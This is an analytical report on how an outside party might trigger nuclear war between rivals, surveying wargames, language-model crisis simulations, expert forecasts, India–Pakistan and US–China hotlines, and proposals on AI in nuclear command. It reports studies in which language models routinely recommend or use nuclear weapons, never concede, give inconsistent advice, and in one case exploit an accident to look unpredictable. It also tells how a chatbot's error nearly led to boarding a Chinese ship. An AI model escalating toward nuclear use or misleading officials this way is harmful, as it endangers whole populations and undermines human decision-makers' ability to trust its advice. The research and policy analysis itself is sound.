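Researchers cannot rerun a real crisis to see whether a forged report would have turned it into a war, so they invent crises for people or software to play out, and ask experts how likely real ones are to end in nuclear use. Games can reveal paths to war that planners had overlooked, and forecasts can rank dangers. Neither can measure how often nuclear wars would happen, because there has never been a war with nuclear strikes on both sides to check them against.

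### Games with human players

RAND, an American research institute, ran one of the few wargames with several states and published the results as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players fought a conventional conflict in East Asia with AI and autonomous systems, and they signaled resolve by choosing how freely those systems could act. A rival facing weapons that respond automatically has less reason to hope the other side will back down. But the speed of the systems also led to unintended escalation.

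RAND judged that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those of de-escalation. It called the study exploratory and recommended more games. A single game shows that machine speed can widen a conflict, but other players might have chosen more cautious settings.

The players' own systems caused the escalation, without any deception by an outsider. Automatic settings would make such deception easier, however, because an outsider would only have to produce a false sensor reading, and no officer would be involved who might ask who really attacked.

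In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a larger experiment with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams played American officials in a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where small Chinese militia vessels confronted an American carrier group. Each team first advised the president and set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. Whatever the team had advised, the weapon then misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia, and the team had to plan what to do next. The experts' choices depended on whether China seemed to want escalation, but the weapon's stated accuracy and its crew's training made no measurable difference.

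The researchers also had three language models simulate the teams, with 80 games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts this closely on ten actions and GPT-4o on nine, so the newer models resembled the experts less. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels when its briefing included the president's priorities, which ranked protecting American lives above avoiding escalation. Describing the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change what the simulated teams did.

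These models are long out of date, so their rates are only of historical interest. The game had no nuclear options, and no third party could affect it. An American weapon's malfunction made the crisis worse, so any resulting war would have been accidental.

### Language models in nuclear crises

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with more parties, from 2024, in which Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight countries through a simulated 14-day crisis. Each simulation began in peace, with an invasion or with a cyberattack, and the models chose from 27 actions. The five models, which are now obsolete, all escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. The reported results concern how far the models escalated, not which countries drew others in, although with eight countries one could in principle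 have set two others fighting.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer language models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented superpowers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announced intention, and the options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

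The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. They never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a time limit.

The 95% rate cannot be an estimate for real crises. At that rate, India and Pakistan would have had about a one in 64 million chance (0.05⁶) of getting through their six crises since 1998 without nuclear use. The game's rules partly explain the high rate, because the side that took the more escalatory action on a turn generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game.

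League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result with AI players in a border dispute between two invented nuclear powers, Red and Blue. Both work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Their players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu. In the first version, the players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. Nuclear attacks began only in the third version, which gave Red the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

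League and Dawson therefore suspect that a game's goals cause much of the escalation. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whom they are answering, blame the models' training texts, which contain much more about coercion than about backing down. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and concede that they cannot settle the question. Compared with Payne, they also changed both the goals and the format of the moves at once.

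*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used real countries, unlike the two simulations above, and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In 76 of its 151 scenarios, a nuclear-armed state faced a crisis and the model had to recommend a course of action. The researchers put different countries into the same scenario. The table shows how often the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

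| State receiving advice | Average of eight models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 31% | 14% | 55% |
| Pakistan | 20% | 9% | 35% |
| Russia | 17% | 11% | 28% |
| China | 12% | 6% | 20% |
| India | 11% | 6% | 16% |
| United States | 10% | 6% | 13% |

Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats, since no model chose nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers. The order partly follows declared doctrine, since China and India have pledged no first use and the other four have not, but doctrine cannot fully explain it because the United States has the lowest rate. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of the differences may be strategically appropriate and that their design cannot show bias. The figures describe the models' advice to a state and are not predictions of what its government would do.

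The advice was also inconsistent. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. On 24% of the questions, the same model recommended both nuclear and non-nuclear options across its answers. If a model recommends a nuclear option one time in five, staff who ask it five times have about a 67% chance of seeing that option at least once (1 − 0.8⁵).

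In one part of the benchmark, the researchers added sentences to the question saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about four points for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, but had no significant effect on the other five models. The added sentences resemble an alarming message arriving during a crisis, but an officer can ask where a warning came from, while the models had no reason to doubt sentences that were part of the question.

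Language can have a larger effect. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate, with 30 runs per condition. When that power was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to launch in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese runs. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the English rate to 93%, while an instruction to reason in Japanese gave 37%.

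American and Japanese officers who consulted the same model about the same crisis might therefore receive different advice. But language did not change the usual outcome for five of the nine models, which launched in most runs in every language. The study also tested French and Portuguese, but not Chinese, Korean, Hindi, Urdu or Russian.

### The missing third party

The table lists who could have started the crisis in each study. It includes *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), which compared six models with student teams in several political simulations, including one about the United States, China and Taiwan.

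| Study | Players | States in the crisis | Could a third party start it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2020 | People | Several in East Asia | In principle, but the reported escalation came from the players' own systems |
| Lamparth and colleagues, 2024 | 214 experts, three models | United States and China | No |
| Rivera and colleagues, 2024 | Five models | Eight | In principle |
| Payne, 2026 | Three models | Two invented | No |
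| *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, 2026 | Students, six models | United States, China and Taiwan | In principle, through Taiwan's choices |
| Jensen and colleagues, 2026 | Eight models | One or two real states per scenario | No |
| Touchent, 2026 | Nine models | Two invented, one without nuclear weapons | No |
| League and Dawson, 2026 | AI players | Two invented | No |

None of these studies reports asking a player to make two others fight, or letting a player forge a signal between them. None covers China, India and Pakistan together. The simulations are therefore evidence about how two rivals might escalate once a crisis has begun. They don't test the catalytic part of the argument, so even a high rate of nuclear use in a two-state game doesn't support the claim that an outsider could have caused it.

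The hidden accidents in Payne's games come closest to a staged attack. In 86% of the games, the software replaced at least one chosen action with a more escalatory one. Only the side whose action had changed knew it was an accident. Its opponent saw a harsher move and had to guess the reason, as a government must when a third party stages an attack. But in a forgery, the accused state knows it did nothing and has a strong reason to say so, whereas Payne's models sometimes chose to exploit their accidents. One wrote that an accident had made it look willing to escalate unpredictably, which might be useful.

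Payne has put the code online, so another researcher could replace the accidents with actions forged by a third state and compare games with and without the forger. Detecting a rise in nuclear use from 10% to 20% of games would take about 200 games of each kind, by the usual statistical standards. League and Dawson say AI players can play hundreds of games in hours. The scoring would also have to change, because the rate of nuclear use is already 95%, which leaves little room for a forger to raise it.

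Running more games would not remove a bias that they all share. League and Dawson compare such a bias to a butcher's thumb on a scale, which makes every weighing wrong by the same amount. In their Napoleonic games, the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier. A model that repeats history in this way might also follow the familiar course of a Kashmir crisis, with India blaming Pakistan, even when the evidence in the game implicated an outsider.

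### Where experts rank the regions

Forecasters work with real pairs of states. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median answer was 5% from the experts and 1% from the superforecasters.

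Participants then divided the risk among five pairs of adversaries, with a remainder for other causes. They gave Russia and NATO the largest share, but spread the risk fairly evenly across that pair, China and the United States, the Korean peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. Experts could choose one of these theatres as their own. The median share for Korea was 20% among experts who had not chosen it and 28% among those who had. The corresponding medians were 20% and 25% for Russia and NATO, 15% and 15% for India and Pakistan, and 10% and 15% for China and the United States. Only the difference over Korea was statistically significant.

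The survey also asked about wars before 2030 and how much each would change the forecast of a nuclear catastrophe. Except for an invasion of Taiwan, each event in the table requires 500 deaths in fighting between the two sides.

| Event before 2030 | Chance, experts | Effect on nuclear risk, experts | Chance, superforecasters | Effect on nuclear risk, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | × 2.3 | 19% | × 1.9 |
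| India and Pakistan | 20% | × 1.4 | 6.5% | × 1 |
| Russia and a NATO country other than the US | 10% | × 3 | 5.5% | × 1.9 |
| China and the United States | 10% | × 1.8 | 6% | × 2 |
| North and South Korea | 8% | × 1.6 | 3.3% | × 1.4 |
| Russia and the United States | 5% | × 3.1 | 1.8% | × 2.8 |
| North Korea and the United States | 4% | × 1.7 | 2% | × 2 |

In the survey, a war in Asia looked more likely than one between Russia and NATO, but less likely to end in catastrophe. The median superforecaster thought a war between India and Pakistan would not change the global risk of catastrophe. For the Middle East, the survey asked about Iran acquiring a nuclear weapon by 2030. Experts put the chance at 25% and thought it would raise the risk by half.

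The experts' estimates varied widely around these medians. For a war between India and Pakistan, the middle half ranged from 5% to 50%. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) treats such disagreement as useful because it gives some sense of how uncertain the forecasts are.

The experts' answers are also not fully consistent. By Bayes' rule, multiplying an event's chance by the factor by which it raises the risk gives the chance that the event will have happened if there is a catastrophe. For an invasion of Taiwan, the experts' medians give 25% × 2.3, or about 58%. Yet experts attributed only 10% to 15% of the risk to China and the United States. Some may have seen an invasion as a sign of a more dangerous world in which another pair of countries might fight. The mismatch may also come from multiplying medians from different groups of experts. Either way, the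 ranking is too rough to support fine distinctions between regions.

The survey is also getting old, since the participants answered before India and Pakistan exchanged missile strikes in May 2025 and before the American war with Iran in 2026. The 2025 fighting probably killed too few people to count as a war under the survey's definition. About as many experts came from South Asia as from the United States, but very few came from East Asia.

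PAX sapiens' *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2026) gives a more recent estimate, a 1.3% baseline risk of nuclear conflict between the two countries through 2030. It found that acute crises raised the risk more than changes in doctrine or signalling did. The estimate covers only the United States and China, so it doesn't show how the risk over Taiwan compares with the risk over Kashmir or Korea. PAX sapiens says the estimate is consistent with earlier ones, but its own programme, the Open Nuclear Network, helped run the 2024 survey, so its estimate and that survey are not fully independent. The Belfer Center lists a later article that appears to present the 2024 survey again, so the article should not count as further confirmation.

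Commentators sometimes rank the regions with more confidence. The headline of Sushant Singh's essay in Global Southasia calls South Asia the world's most likely nuclear flashpoint. Singh contrasts the confidence of India and Pakistan after May 2025 with the caution the superpowers learned from the Cuban missile crisis. That is a reason to think the danger has grown since the survey, but it doesn't show whether nuclear war is now more likely in South Asia than over Korea or Taiwan.

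### From a war between two states to a catalytic one

A forecast of war between India and Pakistan covers every way such a war could begin, including a deliberate attack, an accident and a spiral of precautions. The chance of a catalytic war is only part of it:

chance of catalytic war = chance of war × share of such wars that a third party starts

The second factor, the share of wars that outsiders would start, can reverse a ranking based on the chance of war alone. Suppose one pair of states has a 5% chance of war and outsiders would start 2% of its wars, while another has a 2% chance of war and outsiders would start 20%. The catalytic risk is then 0.1% for the first pair and 0.4% for the second. None of these surveys estimates this share for any pair.

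Sorting wars by pair of countries can also hide the catalyst. If North Korea drew the United States and China into a nuclear war, one expert might assign it to the Korean peninsula and another to China and the United States, and neither answer would record that a third party had started it.

The most relevant forecasts in the 2024 survey concern how a nuclear weapon might be detonated before 2030. Williams and colleagues call a detonation "inadvertent" if the attacker launches because it wrongly believes it is already under attack. This category would include launches caused by forged warnings, sensor faults or misread exercises. The median expert put the chance of an inadvertent detonation anywhere in the world at 1.3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.1%. If either estimate is right, the chance of a nuclear launch caused by a forged warning must be lower still. This limit does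 not apply to every catalytic war, because a militant attack could start a conventional war in which a government later used nuclear weapons deliberately and on accurate information.

It is hard to tell which group is more accurate. In a 2005 survey for the American senator Richard Lugar, 79 security experts gave a median forecast of a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but if 20% was the correct probability, there was an 80% chance of that outcome. The forecasts about Taiwan, Kashmir and Korea concern more likely events, and it will be possible to check them by 2030. Researchers running a new survey could also ask who would start each war, but they would first have to decide whether a militant group based in Pakistan counts as a third party.

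## Agreements, hotlines and proposals

A government that receives an alarming signal can ask the state that seems responsible to explain it. Both regions have hotlines and written agreements for this purpose. Nearly all link only two states, and most predate concerns about AI.

In January 1995, advance notice of a rocket launch failed to prevent a near miss of unintended catalysis. Norway had told Russia weeks earlier that it would launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They thought the rocket might be an American missile fired from a submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated for the first time in a real alert. The alarm ended within minutes, once it was clear from the rocket's path that it was not heading for Russia.

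### What India and Pakistan have signed

India and Pakistan have an unusually full set of agreements for two hostile neighbours.

| Measure | Main terms | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Military hotline, 1971 | A direct line between the directors-general of military operations | Any duty to answer |
| Agreement on nuclear facilities, 1988 | No action aimed at damaging the other's nuclear facilities, and an exchange of lists every 1 January | Accidental damage |
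| Lahore memorandum, 1999 | Immediate notice of any "accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident" that could start a nuclear war | A procedure for giving notice |
| Agreement on missile tests, 2005 | At least three days' notice of a ballistic-missile test | Cruise missiles |
| Agreement on nuclear accidents, 2007 | Immediate notice of an accident with one's own nuclear weapons that could spread fallout or start a nuclear war | Conventional missiles and forged warnings |

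None of these has a verification mechanism, so each government has to take the other's word that its list is complete or that an explosion was an accident.

The stray BrahMos of 2022 was a cruise missile without a nuclear warhead, and India had not planned to launch it, so neither the 2005 nor the 2007 agreement applied. The Lahore memorandum arguably did, but India did not use the hotline to explain what had happened.

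The word "unexplained" in the Lahore memorandum comes closest to covering a third party's forgery, because a government can report an unexplained incident without knowing who caused it. A 1971 American–Soviet agreement went further, requiring each superpower to tell the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, and if this could lead to nuclear war. A government that found an intruder in its radar network would therefore have had to tell its rival, even if it suspected that rival of the intrusion. India and Pakistan could copy that clause without agreeing on who the likely intruders are.

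The 1988 agreement has proved the most durable. Pakistan claimed the right to suspend all its bilateral agreements with India in April 2025, yet the two governments exchanged their lists of nuclear facilities as usual on 1 January 2026. The lists are secret, so outsiders don't know whether they include Kirana Hills. Even if they do, a munition that hit the site by accident would probably not have broken the agreement. India and Pakistan also promised not to encourage attacks by others, so Pakistan could see a militant group's drone attack on one of its reactors as an Indian breach.

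### Which calls were answered

| States | Channel | A recent test |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | Military hotline | In May 2025 each side failed to get through or was rebuffed before they agreed to a ceasefire |
| India and China | Lines and meetings between local commanders | In June 2020 officers met within a day of the deadly border clash |
| United States and China | Defence telephone link, set up in 2008 | In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon |
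| North and South Korea | Military and liaison lines | North Korea stopped answering routine calls in April 2023 |
| North Korea and the US-led United Nations Command | Telephone at Panmunjom, on the border | In July 2023 North Korea acknowledged a message about an American soldier who had run across |

The equipment worked in most of these cases, and the failures were largely political. India's director-general of military operations said he tried to explain the first strikes to his Pakistani counterpart on 7 May 2025 and was brusquely turned down. China has repeatedly suspended military talks to show displeasure, as it did after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan in 2022. Chinese officials have also argued that crisis channels encourage American ships and aircraft to take risks near China's coast. If a third party strikes during a quarrel, the victims are therefore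 likely to be at their least willing to talk.

The line at Panmunjom is an exception, perhaps because the two sides can use it without making a political concession. But it links North Korea to a military command, not to the South Korean government. The two Koreas argued publicly about the drones of October 2024.

India and China have no agreement about nuclear weapons, but a 1996 agreement restricts firing and explosions within two kilometres of the line between their armies. India's foreign minister said the soldiers in the 2020 clash were carrying firearms but followed long-standing practice in not using them. The restriction probably kept the death toll down, and it required no telephone call or inspection.

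Relations between the United States and China have improved since the balloon incident, and their presidents met three times in 2026. After the September meeting, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The work on military communications may matter more in a crisis than the AI channel.

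### What a denial is worth

If the accused state answers the call, it will deny the launch whether or not it is guilty. By Bayes' rule, a denial that is equally likely in either case should not change the caller's estimate, so the 67% suspicion in the earlier crisis example stays at 67% after the call.

Evidence can change how strongly a government is suspected. Suppose an innocent government could show live pictures of its launchers in their shelters 80% of the time, while a guilty one could produce convincing pictures only 10% of the time. If the odds of guilt started at 2 to 1 (about 67%), the pictures would lower them to 1 to 4 (2 × 10/80), or 20%. If AI let a guilty government fake such pictures half the time, the same pictures would lower the probability of guilt only to about 56%. Synthetic media therefore make it harder for an innocent state to clear itself, as well as helping an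 outsider to frame it.

Evidence from a third party is harder to dismiss than a denial from the accused state. Around New Year's Day 2000, Russian and American officers monitored missile-warning data together in Colorado in case the millennium computer bug caused false alarms. The two governments agreed in 2000 to open a permanent centre in Moscow but never did. The United States could likewise use its satellites to tell India and Pakistan whether any rocket had been launched. Confirmation would often come too late to affect a decision during the supposed flight, but it could stop a false track from prompting a later mobilisation.

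Defence attachés can also inspect a site or deliver evidence in person. India and Pakistan expelled each other's attachés within two days of the Pahalgam massacre, just before they would have been most useful.

### Two-sided agreements and a three-sided risk

Of the three pairs among China, India and Pakistan, only India and Pakistan have nuclear agreements meant to prevent a war between them. China and Pakistan are partners and see no need for any. China avoids nuclear talks with India because they might imply that it accepts India as a nuclear-armed state, a status the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not give India.

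In 1998 Pakistan proposed a "strategic restraint regime" that would have limited both countries' nuclear and conventional forces. India refused, partly because this would also have limited what it could deploy against China. India would want China to accept restraint first, but China says the United States and Russia should reduce their much larger arsenals before it joins any talks on limits. In 2004 India's foreign minister, Natwar Singh, suggested that China, India and Pakistan work out a common nuclear doctrine, but they never did.

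A hotline between two states can still help against a third party's forgery if each can persuade the other that it is innocent, but it cannot identify the forger. If India and Pakistan both deny responsibility for an intrusion and suspect that it passed through Chinese networks, they need China's records, but they have no agreed way to request them jointly. India would also have reason to distrust anything China said in Pakistan's favour.

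Adding an outside power raises a different problem, because India insists on settling its disputes with Pakistan bilaterally under the 1972 Simla Agreement and rejects mediation. In practice, though, it has taken American calls in every recent crisis. India might accept a technical arrangement, in which an outsider supplied satellite data and offered no opinion on Kashmir, more readily than a formal mediator.

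East Asia has more pairs of nuclear-armed states than the China–India–Pakistan triangle, but agreements cover them less fully. The United States and Russia still have the 1971 agreement, and Russia and China agreed in 2009 to notify each other of missile launches. The United States and China have no equivalent agreement, although China gave Washington some notice of its Pacific missile test in 2024. Perry World House reports that China carried out another such test in July 2026. North Korea is outside all of these arrangements, and its missile launches would be the hardest to explain quickly.

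### Promises about human control

The best-known agreement on AI and nuclear weapons is one sentence from a November 2024 meeting in Peru, where Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It is a political statement with no definitions, inspections or penalties. The SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds broad support for the principle but little agreement about which actions leading up to the decision it covers.

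The 2022 American nuclear policy promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. This is broader than the 2024 sentence because it also covers the information a president receives. Pakistan endorsed a 2024 blueprint on responsible military AI that calls for human control in nuclear decisions. India has no clear official position on AI in nuclear command, according to Su and colleagues, though retired officers have urged it to adopt one. Khan notes that Pakistan wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons in general, while India prefers non-binding norms. Neither country has shown support for letting machines decide on nuclear use.

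In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it. The resolution is not binding, so the vote mainly shows that most states without nuclear weapons want a stronger commitment than the largest nuclear powers will accept. Su and colleagues report that officials from some non-nuclear states worry, in private meetings, that stressing human control could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

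In September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification. She treats them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other, rather than as arms control.

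Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both governments mean this, it greatly extends the 2024 statement, from nuclear use to all military decisions that use AI. But this is one official's account of a conversation, and the two leaders disagree about how far to go. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

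Neither promise would have prevented the near-boarding of a Chinese ship in spring 2026. The 2024 statement covers only nuclear use. The operation would have complied with the wider promise because people made every decision in it, although they had the facts wrong. People also stopped the operation, so human involvement was valuable, but requiring it does not ensure that anyone checks the evidence. A more useful rule would require someone who had not used the chatbot to read the original intercepts before any force moved against a nuclear-armed state.

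### Proposals for new hotlines

Su and colleagues suggest hotlines for AI-related military operations and think they could be particularly useful to India and Pakistan. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University has proposed one between the American and Chinese armed forces. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) describes his proposals, which came out of unofficial talks between experts from the two countries. He worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other might take the response for an attack and retaliate.

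An outsider could set off the same sequence by planting the suspicious activity. A call might stop it if the two militaries compared records and found that neither had made the first move. Comparing records would require them to reveal something about their defences. The exchange would also have to pause long enough for people to talk, and Jiang warns that automated exchanges in cyberspace may move too fast for that.

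A hotline could not help with a false missile track between India and Pakistan, because the track would disappear within minutes. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, who said Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming BrahMos missile carried a nuclear warhead. A hotline would be more useful against forged images of Pakistani launch preparations, since India would have time to ask about them and Pakistan might be able to offer proof that they were forged.

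Khan's version is narrower and better suited to recent experience in South Asia. She proposes a dedicated channel for drone incidents, with agreed procedures for working out who sent a drone. The two militaries would tell each other which systems they had engaged, what had been spoofed and what they had misidentified. In May 2025 this might have exposed a stray drone from a militant group, but only if Pakistan had been willing to say which drones were its own instead of denying them all. A state that wants to keep its deniability in a limited war is less able to disown an attack that somebody else carried out.

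The official American–Chinese channel may not cover forgeries. Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other quickly about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If a militant group used freely available software to forge an American order, neither government's laboratories would have an incident to report. Public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

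A hotline caller can also report only what it knows. If Americans had boarded the Chinese ship, Washington could have used a hotline to explain why, but its explanation would have repeated the chatbot's mistake. Washington could not have apologised until somebody found the error.

### Red lines and internal checks

Jiang proposes banning AI from deciding on nuclear use or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, and adding protection for energy, finance and health care. Khan suggests an informal understanding between India and Pakistan not to conduct cyber operations against infrastructure close to nuclear command. Neither promise would bind a third party. But if the two rivals believed each other, they would have more reason to suspect an outsider when they found an intruder. In the earlier crisis example, halving the weight on a genuine attack from 50 to 25 would reduce the chance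 that the rival was guilty from 67% to 50%. If they did not believe each other, the promise would not help, and someone who planted false evidence of a breach could give the victim a new grievance.

Jiang also wants the United States and China to define "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same phrase for different degrees of autonomy. Su and colleagues note that American policy on autonomous weapons instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", while Russia objects to discussing degrees of human involvement at all. A shared definition would help against forgeries if it specified what information the human must have and how long they must have to examine it.

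Su and colleagues propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, none of which is thought to be in operation yet. The ban might have to cover dual-capable platforms as well, so that states could not evade it by calling a weapon conventional. It would prevent a false signal from triggering a nuclear launch without a human decision, but the person deciding could still believe the signal.

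Some of the most effective measures against a forger would not require India or Pakistan to reach an agreement with each other or with China. Khan suggests that both militaries adopt a "pause-and-verify" rule for automated air defences, requiring a second confirmation before the systems expand their list of targets during an ambiguous alert. This need not stop a battery from firing at an incoming missile, so it would weaken defences less than a general delay. Su and colleagues recommend including AI model failures and threats to information security in reviews of nuclear safeguards, and training diplomats and officers to recognise synthetic content.

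The drawback of a unilateral check is that the rival cannot see it. Pakistan might adopt a strict rule against acting on unconfirmed images while India still assumed that Pakistan would act at once. The two could publish the outlines of their rules, as India did with its nuclear command structure in 2003, and keep the technical details secret. A forger would then learn that a second source was required, but would still have to corrupt that source.

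Perry World House has begun a project to find measures that the United States and China might both accept, taking other nuclear powers' views into account. It thinks agreements about AI and nuclear weapons together may be easier to reach than agreements about either subject alone. It also plays down the objection that AI changes too quickly to regulate, arguing that armed forces take years to absorb a new technology. That argument supports rules about warning networks better than rules about forgery, because a militant group or a private company can use a new model without retraining an army. The analyst in the ship incident needed only a chatbot.
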